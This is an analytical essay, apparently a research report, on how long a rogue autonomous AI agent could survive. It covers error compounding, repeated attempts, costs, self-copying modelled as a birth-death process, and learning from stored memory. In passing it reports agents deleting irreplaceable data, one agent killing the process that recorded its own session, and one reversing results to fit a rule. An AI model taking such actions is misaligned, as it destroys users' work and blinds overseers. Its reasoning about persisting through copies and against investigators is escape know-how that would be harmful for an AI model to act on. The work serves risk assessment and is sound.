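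Agents can also build on a mistake by working correctly from a wrong result. The experiment doesn't count this as an error, and reasoning may not prevent it. If the total is wrong after turn 10 and the model adds the next number correctly, Sinha and colleagues count turn 11 as correct, even though the total will stay wrong until somebody recalculates it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that reuse a faulty table or a mistaken diagnosis and produce work that is "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong."

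Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic work, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that agents repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates based on the annotations. An agent might repeat a failed action because the record contains failures, or just because it can't find a better one.

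### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined 2,518 runs of agents on real tasks in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that took the agent off any path to a solution.

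After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The 30.5% measures whether the agent rescued its task before the run ended. A rogue agent that ruined one task could often carry on with another, so the figure can't be used directly in the repair formula. But it suggests that nobody should assume a repair rate of 99% without evidence.

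Wrong steps also tended to come in strings. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Unlike the experiment with the running totals, this doesn't show that one error caused the next, because a difficult task could produce both. For the repair formula, it makes more sense to count a whole string as one serious error and ask whether the agent recovers from it.

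Software agents recovered from mistakes far more often than computer-use agents. They didn't identify the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests can reveal an error and confirm that a repair worked. The two sets of tasks surely differ in other ways, but the explanation is plausible, and the pattern held across the four scaffolds the researchers compared.

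Some of the mistakes could not be undone. A safety audit of the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. One agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The evaluators' scoring program counted the task as solved. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its own session.

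Agents took 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and the software and computer-use runs averaged only about 30 steps. At that rate, an agent that did the equivalent of 20 runs a day would take an unsafe action about every two days. Most of these actions wouldn't end the agent's existence, but it would take only one in a few months to do so.

### Where errors enter and when they show

The formula also assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" but not a confirmed law. It cites two studies in which failures cluster or are preceded by warning signs.

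*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by coding agents, dividing each into searching for the relevant code, reading it and editing it. Among failures caused by poor edits, the most common pattern was that the agent reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it. In five runs, the agent produced exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it. Saving the code at the right moment would have rescued all five. More time therefore gives an agent more chances to break correct code as well as to fix its mistakes.

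The evidence for advance signs is weaker than the survey suggests. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which an agent acknowledged a conflict and then carried on without resolving it. One agent noticed that its analysis contradicted a rule it had been told to follow, so it reversed the conflicting results to fit the rule. Of the 16 runs with this pattern, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 runs without it.

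That difference is large, but it comes from only 44 runs. With a second model, the failure rates were 75% and 55%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The sign also typically came late, 83% to 84% of the way through a run, and it was absent in 13 of the first model's 28 failures.

Errors seem to enter long before the failure shows. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, that error typically entered 18% of the way through, and another two thirds of the run passed before the failure showed. Most often, the agents had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, or had asserted something they never checked.

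In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. Even when agents responded to a problem, they never removed the error completely. For instance, they might change the next action but keep the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

These results probably understate how often agents repair their mistakes, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. An agent that noticed its error early and fixed it completely would probably not appear in their data. An AI model also did the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. The study can still show how unrepaired errors survive. Restoring the agent's own earlier state from a backup would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, which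 the restored agent would have followed again.

Errors can spread further in work that depends on many earlier results. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, errors specific to long work accounted for a share of failures that ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these errors was a wrong intermediate result that carried over into later turns.

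### Recovery in a survival game

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models in a multiplayer game that doesn't reset after each task, so anything an agent builds or uses up stays built or used up. Characters need food and rest, and they can gather materials, make equipment, build houses and explore dungeons. Agents can also write programs that keep playing between their decisions. The paper compared 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, by having them play together in one new world for seven hours, all with the same scaffold.

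Most agents eventually recovered when the game made a problem obvious. Every agent whose character ran out of food managed to feed it again. Every agent that tried to build in an invalid place eventually found a valid one. All but one of the agents that lacked materials or suffered a setback in combat later completed an item or won a fight.

Some agents took a very long time to repair their mistakes. MiMo-v2.6-pro was rejected 468 times for choosing invalid building sites and succeeded seven times. These failures had little consequence in the game, where even a character that was knocked down could return. Outside the game, a rogue agent might run out of money or attract attention long before it had failed that many times.

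Retrying can also cause new errors. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which the agent retried an action after its confirmation went missing. In 53% of trials, the action took effect twice, so a payment, for example, would have been made twice.

The agents did much worse at things that nothing prompted them to do. Ten of the 14 learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal. Twelve filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots, so they entered dungeons poorly protected.

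The clearest example is a door lock. Five agents completed all 37 pieces of a house, a long job with a visible progress counter. The instructions for fitting a lock were on the same page as those for the house, and the lock needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Three agents fitted it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things as soon as the counter reached 37.

Lin and colleagues interpret this as agents losing track of details over a long run. That may be right, but an agent could also have decided that a lock or a second recipe wasn't worth the trouble. The game counts these omissions as missing achievements, which aren't quite the same as mistakes. With only one run per model, the differences between models may not mean much. The contrast between recovery and omission is more convincing because it appears in most of the models.

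### Faults that nothing signals

The changes that Wijk expected over a year include some problems that are obvious and some that cause no errors. If a website closes, the agent's next request to it fails, which shows that the agent needs an alternative. If a competitor's product slowly makes the agent's own unprofitable, every program may keep working while the money runs down. An unpaid bill would eventually make the problem clear, but by then it may be too late.

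Silent errors can account for most of the risk even when they are rare. Suppose the earlier agent, which makes 45 serious errors a month, gets a clear signal from 98% of them and repairs 99.9% of those. The other 2%, about one a month, are silent, and it repairs half of them in time. Its chance of lasting 30 days is then 61%. Repairing all of the obvious errors would raise this only to 64%, whereas repairing 90% of the silent ones would raise it to 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record of recovering from error messages is weak evidence that an agent will last for months.

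Agents sometimes notice errors even when they get no error message. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made agents' tools malfunction. The agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

A long-running agent could also set aside time to check its work, but stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided. The strongest model got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because the ones it still made were harder to find. Even so, only about 5% of its answers were wrong after correction, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

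A separate checker may catch mistakes better than the agent itself. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in other agents' runs, and the best of them found it in less than a third of the software and computer-use runs. A small model that the researchers trained for this task did better than these much larger ones, even in scientific work that its training hadn't included. Models can therefore learn to find silent faults, so today's poor results may not last.

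A checker that reads only the agent's records can't catch an error unless those records contain evidence of it. In 27 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, nothing in the record contradicted the error before the failure. To catch such an error, an agent would have to look for new evidence while everything seems to be working, for example by testing whether a backup can be restored.

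## How much do repeated attempts add?

An agent that can't repair a mistake can often start the task again. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. An evaluator who ran the agent six times, as METR does with each task, would see six failures 94% of the time. The task would seem too hard for the agent, although the agent would probably succeed if it had months to keep trying.

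This formula works for a single task on which the agent has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. But a benchmark score of 1% is usually an average over many tasks, and applying the formula to an average can give a badly wrong answer.

### Tasks the agent can never do

Suppose an agent always completes the same 1% of tasks and can never complete the others. It scores 1% on the first attempt, like an agent with a 1% chance at every task, but it still scores 1% after 100 attempts. Repeated runs on METR's tasks showed that real agents fall between these two cases.

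| Attempts at each task | Tasks completed if every task has a 1% chance | Tasks completed if the chances vary widely | Tasks completed if 1% are certain and the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 37% | 1% |

The column for widely varying chances uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. The average chance is still 1%, but about two thirds of the tasks have a chance below 0.1%.

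In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave small models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B's success rate rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. An agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts, so their chance of success on each attempt was either zero or too small for repetition to help. All these models are far weaker than today's, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

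Brown and colleagues found that average success often followed a power law, a curve on which multiplying the attempts by ten always has the same proportional effect. The formula for a single task predicts much faster progress, with each extra attempt cutting the chance of continued failure by a constant factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both can be true. Each task follows the formula, but p differs greatly between tasks. The agent soon solves the easy tasks, so those left are increasingly ones at which it almost never succeeds.

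Suppose p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts therefore leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, and 99 leave 1%. By contrast, on a single task with p = 50%, seven attempts bring the chance of failure below 1%.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. When b is smaller, more tasks are nearly impossible and gains are slower. The table's widely varying chances have b = 0.1, so ten times as many attempts eventually reduce the unsolved share by only about a fifth.

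This lets evaluators forecast the results of many attempts from relatively few, by estimating how p varies across tasks and calculating the rest. In simulations where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the right answer, this took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computing the usual method needed. But a task with no successes in 100 attempts might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, or no chance at all. The forecast has to assume how many tasks are of each kind, and months of retrying would make the most difference on tasks like these.

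Two runs can be enough to show that a model is more likely to solve some problems than others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. If its chance of success had been the same for every problem and independent between runs, it would be expected to solve about 11.

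### Knowing which attempt worked

The formula counts the agent as successful if any attempt works, even if the agent can't tell which one did. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a Llama model answer mathematics problems repeatedly. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer without seeing the solutions, using majority votes and a second model that scored the answers. The method that gained most from the extra attempts picked correctly for 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

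Automatic tests usually help, but they can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that, for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at UK AISI, studied how feedback affects newer models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six GPT and Claude models on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the model received a score in half the runs and only confirmation that its answer had been saved in the other half.

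Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Further attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. On software repairs, the gains were 16 and 13 points. The researchers found no statistically clear difference on mathematics, command-line work or medical questions. All these figures are based on the best answer in each run, even though models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, especially on the medical questions.

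The attempts were also far from independent. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of the runs on mathematics, medicine and software repair ended because the model had given at least three equivalent answers in a row. Most of the benefit on these benchmarks came from the first three or four answers. An agent that learned from its failures might try something different, but retrying alone doesn't ensure that.

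A rogue agent would get clear feedback on some attempts, for example by seeing whether a program starts or a customer pays, but much less on whether a business plan would stay profitable.

### When a failed attempt can be the last

Failing a benchmark task costs the agent nothing, but outside a test, some failures are terminal. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the agent's run for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the run with probability (1 − p)q, or leaves the agent where it started. If W is its chance of ever succeeding,

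W = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)W

and therefore

W = p/(p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of terminal failure (q), the agent's chance of ever succeeding (W) is 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Its chance of succeeding within the first 50 attempts is already 16%, so thousands more would add almost nothing. With no risk of terminal failure, it would almost certainly succeed eventually.

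| Chance that a failed attempt is terminal | Gets past one obstacle, p = 1% | Gets past ten in a row, p = 1% | Gets past one obstacle, p = 10% | Gets past ten in a row, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 39% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 92% | 42% |
| 5% | 17% | practically 0 | 69% | 2% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to q. If an agent is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, it can face about ten times the risk per failure with the same result. An agent would also meet many obstacles over several months, so it might not get past all of them even with a good chance at each one.

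We learn much more about p than about q from tests. UK AISI's cyber ranges, for example, are simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack. UK AISI warns that the ranges lack security features found in real environments, which makes them easier targets. When an attempt fails, the evaluators just start another.

### What a success costs

An agent with a constant chance p of success on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p. In a review of ways to quantify ability, METR (2026) credits this measure to Erol and colleagues, who call it cost-of-pass.

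A company with plenty of money may not mind if its agent needs many attempts at an important problem, but a rogue agent that pays for its own computing has to earn back what it spends on failed attempts. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, and the agent loses money on any job that pays less than that.

The agent also needs more starting money than the average suggests. With exactly $1,000, it can afford 100 attempts and has a 37% chance of spending everything before its first success. It would need about $3,000 to reduce that risk to 5%. Running out of money could be a terminal failure, so an agent that starts with too little might fail even if its strategy is profitable on average.

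Several attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one attempt with a better model. Brown and colleagues calculated that, at 2024 prices, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 30% of their software faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. This works when a test can identify the successful repair. Without such a test, finding that repair would add to the cost.

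The agent also has to decide when to abandon an attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, measured cost per success on difficult cyber tasks at different spending limits. As the limit increased, the cost per success fell at first because longer attempts had time to succeed, then rose as more of the money went to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal error or couldn't solve the problem. At AISI's highest limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a well-funded agent could afford many attempts at tasks like these.

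### What larger budgets have bought

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Agents did better than the experts when time was short, but humans gained more from extra hours. In July 2026, METR still thought that agents' scores flattened sooner than humans' on most tasks, citing RE-Bench as its example, but said this could change. RE-Bench tested models that are now two years old, so its results can't show whether the pattern still holds.

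Newer evidence shows that agents have become better at using large budgets, although it doesn't compare them with humans. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when they could use between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

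AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the same models' 80% time horizon was an estimated 14 hours. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had said in May that the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours. Even so, testing with the smaller budget evidently led to a large underestimate of what these agents could do.

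The gains still diminish as token budgets grow. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point took more tokens than the last. MIRI, a research non-profit, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models from every period it examined eventually plateaued. AISI's tests of newer models often ended before reaching a plateau. For an agent that runs for months, the plateau matters more than the rate of improvement before it, because more tokens stop helping once the agent reaches it.

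Large budgets can also let agents complete long tasks that they could not complete in many short attempts. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens would have used as many tokens as one full-length attempt, but all ten would probably have failed.

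At the full budget, retrying does look valuable. GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. But three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, at least one of five attempts would succeed only 30% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was 42% with one run and 61% with ten. On mathematics, software repairs and command-line work, where the agents used tools and built on earlier steps, ten runs raised the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. They did better on those tasks only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models generally gained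 less from splitting the budget, and some did worse. On some tasks, therefore, frequent restarts can't replace the ability to keep one attempt going for weeks.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers unusually good evidence on how much retrying helps. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested agents on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so it could check whether it had succeeded. In the official test, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

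Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says these attempts don't count towards the benchmark score because they followed no fixed procedure. Astra solved five conjectures across the official run and the further attempts.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
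| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, Astra would have solved about 13 different conjectures at least once, and would almost never have solved any conjecture on all six attempts. Instead, most of its successes were repeats on two conjectures it could solve reliably.

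One of the three additional solutions came from the official run, where Astra disproved conjecture 1 for $405. This was possible because an error in the assumed prices let attempts continue to about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it exceeded the $300 limit. The solution to conjecture 571 cost $617, more than any attempt in the official run. Conjecture 548 is a better example of what retrying can do. Astra failed on it in the official run after spending well over $500, then solved it in another attempt for $363. A larger budget wasn't necessary, though a change in the set-up might have helped.

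The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost an average of over $65,000 each. Costs varied enormously between conjectures. Conjecture 74 cost about $160 per success, but the agent spent a great deal on the other 56 conjectures without solving any of them.

That doesn't show that those 56 were impossible for Astra. Three failed attempts at one conjecture are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Across all 172 attempts, the average chance of success was probably below 2%, but a few conjectures could still have had a much higher chance. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in one release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least five of those 17 must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed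 to solve.

Time also limits how often an agent can retry. If it spent the full 72 hours on each attempt and made them one after another, it could make only ten in a month. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. To make a hundred attempts in a month, it would need to run ten at once.

### Copies as parallel attempts

A rogue agent could make attempts in parallel by running copies of itself. Copies would also protect it against terminal failures, because the line continues as long as one copy is running. A birth-death model, which biologists use to study whether populations die out, gives a rough idea of how much protection copies offer.

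Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day and fails for good at an average rate of d per day, independently of the others. Let x be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The founder fails before making a copy with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise, there are now two copies, and the line dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability x². Therefore

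x = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d))x²

This rearranges to (x − 1)(bx − d) = 0, so x is either 1 or d/b. If copies fail at least as fast as they multiply (d ≥ b), the line is certain to die out. If they multiply faster than they fail (b > d), one founder's line dies out with probability d/b, and the lines of n founders all die out with probability (d/b)^n.

For example, suppose copies last 30 days on average and make a new copy every 20 days. A single founder's line has a 67% chance of dying out, but with ten founders the chance that every line dies out is under 2%. Most of the danger comes early. The single founder's line has a 44% chance of dying out in the first 30 days and a 61% chance in the first 90. If it survives 90 days, it probably has several copies and only about a 15% chance of ever dying out.

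Even a line of copies that is certain to die out eventually can last a long time. If each copy fails after 30 days on average and makes a new copy every 30 days on average, the line has about a 9% chance of still running after 300 days. A single agent with the same failure rate that made no copies would have about a one in 22,000 chance.

Nobody has measured b or d for a rogue agent. The success rate in Palisade's copying experiment isn't an estimate of b, because a rogue agent would also have to pay for each new machine. Both b and d would probably change as the number of copies grew. Copies selling the same service might compete for customers, which would leave less money for further copying.

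The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that copies fail independently. They would have the same weights and probably the same scaffold, so one fault could stop all of them. If a service they all used shut down, every copy would need to replace it at the same time. A false belief could also spread through the notes that one copy passed on to the others.

If such a shared failure happens once a year on average, the line has at most a 78% chance of surviving 90 days and a 37% chance of surviving a year, however many copies it has. It is certain to die out eventually, even if b is much larger than d.

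Human opposition could be a shared failure of this kind. Investigators who found one copy would know what to look for elsewhere, and a larger line would give them more copies to find. METR judged in early 2026 that agents couldn't make a deployment that would withstand such an effort. If that is still true, additional copies would help an agent survive ordinary breakdowns much more than a determined search.

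## Does stored experience make an agent better with time?

An agent that makes independent attempts at a task learns nothing from earlier ones. If it keeps notes, its chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next, or fall if the notes are wrong. Researchers have tested this by running agents through sequences of related tasks with and without memory of earlier tasks. Memory helped most when similar problems recurred and the agent could tell whether it had succeeded. On more varied work it often helped little, and it sometimes made agents much worse.

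### How a model with fixed weights can learn

Using a model doesn't normally change its weights. An agent can still learn because its scaffold can save text from earlier work and show it to the model later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces this possibility to 2020, when researchers showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The agent's own past work can supply the examples. The process has five steps:

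1. The agent attempts a task, and the scaffold records what it did and what happened.
2. The model extracts something reusable from the record, such as a fact, a warning or a working program.
3. The scaffold stores it outside the model.
4. When a new task arrives, the scaffold searches the store for anything relevant.
5. The scaffold adds what it finds to the prompt, and the model acts on it.

In one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to answer questions about a shop's database without any description of its tables. It discovers by trial and error that electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. If it writes this down, it can answer later questions about prices with fewer searches.

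Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, express the loop in two lines:

output = F(x, R(M, x))

new M = U(M, m)

Here x is the task, M is the memory, R is the search, F is the model, m is the new entry, and U is the rule for updating the memory. The search can return the wrong entry, the new entry can be false, and the update can delete useful entries or keep outdated ones.

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. In Reflexion, the model writes a short explanation of why an attempt failed, and the scaffold includes it in the next attempt at the same task. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises such methods for building their context for a single interaction, so that knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, keeps more. It writes small programs to act in the game, saves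 the working ones in a library, and reuses them for similar jobs.

Later designs differ mainly in what they keep. The simplest keeps the agent's whole record in its context window until the window is full. Others have the agent maintain a notepad, or use a program such as Mem0 to extract facts and look up the most relevant ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) introduced a playbook of lessons that the agent keeps revising. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes ACE's workflow as generation (the agent makes an attempt), reflection (it draws lessons from the attempt) and curation (it edits the playbook).

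Agents increasingly keep working files and programs as well as lessons. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a lasting workspace of files, logs and tools, plus a set of "skills", which are reusable procedures that can include their own checks and instructions for recovering from errors. A rogue agent with such a workspace would not have to work out how to restart its server every time the server stopped.

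### What carried-over memory added

Asawa and colleagues compared agents that carried their memory from one problem to the next with the same agents starting afresh on every problem. They used six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems, and measured the gain from memory as

gain = (score with memory − score without)/(highest possible score − score without)

A gain of 0% means memory made no difference, and 100% means it raised the agent to the highest possible score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole record in its context window, had the highest average gain, 25.4%. The paper's totals for each task give these averages per problem for that agent.

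| Task | Problems in the sequence | Score without memory | Score with memory | Highest possible score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Repairing software | 19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 7% |
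| Playing poker | 120 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the average gain, which would be 16% without it. The result for software repair is also uncertain, because the agent's scores with and without memory were close throughout the sequence, and the researchers ran each agent without memory only once.

The gain from memory developed differently from task to task. In sales forecasting, it appeared by the third problem and then held steady. The agent's average score was already 0.83 out of 1, so it had little room to improve. In the radio task, the gain grew steadily as the agent added transmitters to its map. But the test revealed new transmitters in three stages, so the agent still had something to learn until late in the sequence. In poker and the medical studies, memory made little difference at any point.

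More elaborate memory systems did not reliably help more. With GPT-5.4, the average gain was 20.1% when the agent kept its whole record, 20.2% with Mem0, 8.6% with ACE and 7.8% with a notepad. ACE also cost $62.80 to run through all six tasks, more than three times as much as keeping the record. Despite its low average gain, ACE had the highest score of any system on software repair.

The full record of an agent that runs for months will outgrow its context window, so the agent has to select or summarise. The designs that did this had mixed results. Claude Code, a commercial scaffold that automatically shortens long histories, gained 23.9% on average with Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the result for the full record. This is encouraging for long-running agents, although the sequences were short.

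A more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% when it kept its whole record, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. All the models in the comparison now have successors, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

### Why repetition matters

Wei and colleagues found much larger benefits in some simulated environments, such as ALFWorld's household tasks. Their agents worked through a stream of tasks and received feedback on whether they had succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate across four environments was 57% with a standard agent loop and 78% with ReMem, a design that lets the agent prune and reorganise its memory as it works. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 32% to 50%.

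Some of that improvement may come from the extra thinking that ReMem allows before each action. A simpler design that only looked up similar past tasks raised Claude's success rate to 63%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better even without memory.

Memory helped much less on separate questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. With Claude, ReMem averaged 0.58, compared with 0.54 without memory. With Gemini, it averaged 0.65, compared with 0.59. Several other memory designs scored below the model without memory.

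Wei and colleagues found that ReMem gained more on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation between similarity and gain of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. Experience also made agents more efficient. On ALFWorld, ReMem needed an average of 11.5 steps per task, compared with 22.6 for the basic history method. Needing fewer steps could help a rogue agent even if its success rate didn't change, because each step costs money and gives it another chance to make a mistake.

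Task order also mattered. With the simple lookup design, Claude averaged 69% success when it did the hard tasks first and 57% when it did the easy ones first. The researchers suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better. If so, an agent's performance after three months could depend partly on which problems it happened to get in its first week.

### How stored experience goes wrong

Halfway through the database task, Asawa and colleagues changed the database. Among other things, they added a column of updated electronics prices and left the old column in place. An agent that trusted its notes could keep reading the old column and get a plausible answer with no error message. The researchers found that agents often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

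For as long as it ran, a rogue agent would face the ordinary changes that Wijk described. A note about a supplier's prices might be right in the first week and wrong by the tenth. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, points out that nothing marks such a note as expired. A search can even return an old summary instead of newer evidence because the summary is a better match.

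Some notes are wrong from the start. In one sales forecast, the agent received a single overall score of 0.945 and concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York. It then predicted almost flat sales for five years. When its next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year. The agent couldn't tell from an overall score which product had caused the error, but it drew a specific lesson both times.

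Notes can make an agent perform much worse than it would with no memory. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds with no memory, 340 with its full record and only 115 with a notepad (a big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory bets). The opponent's style changed four times during the sequence, so the agent may have applied notes about one style to the next. Asawa and colleagues attribute much of the harm from memory across their tasks to false generalisations and outdated beliefs.

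Storing failures can also hurt an agent that doesn't examine them. When Wei and colleagues let the simple lookup design also save failed attempts, Gemini's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 25%, about the same as its rate with the standard loop. A record of errors can lead to more errors, as the running-total experiment showed, but an agent can also learn from failures if it handles them well. When ReMem also stored failures, Gemini's rate fell only from 66% to 57%, and Claude's stayed at 92%.

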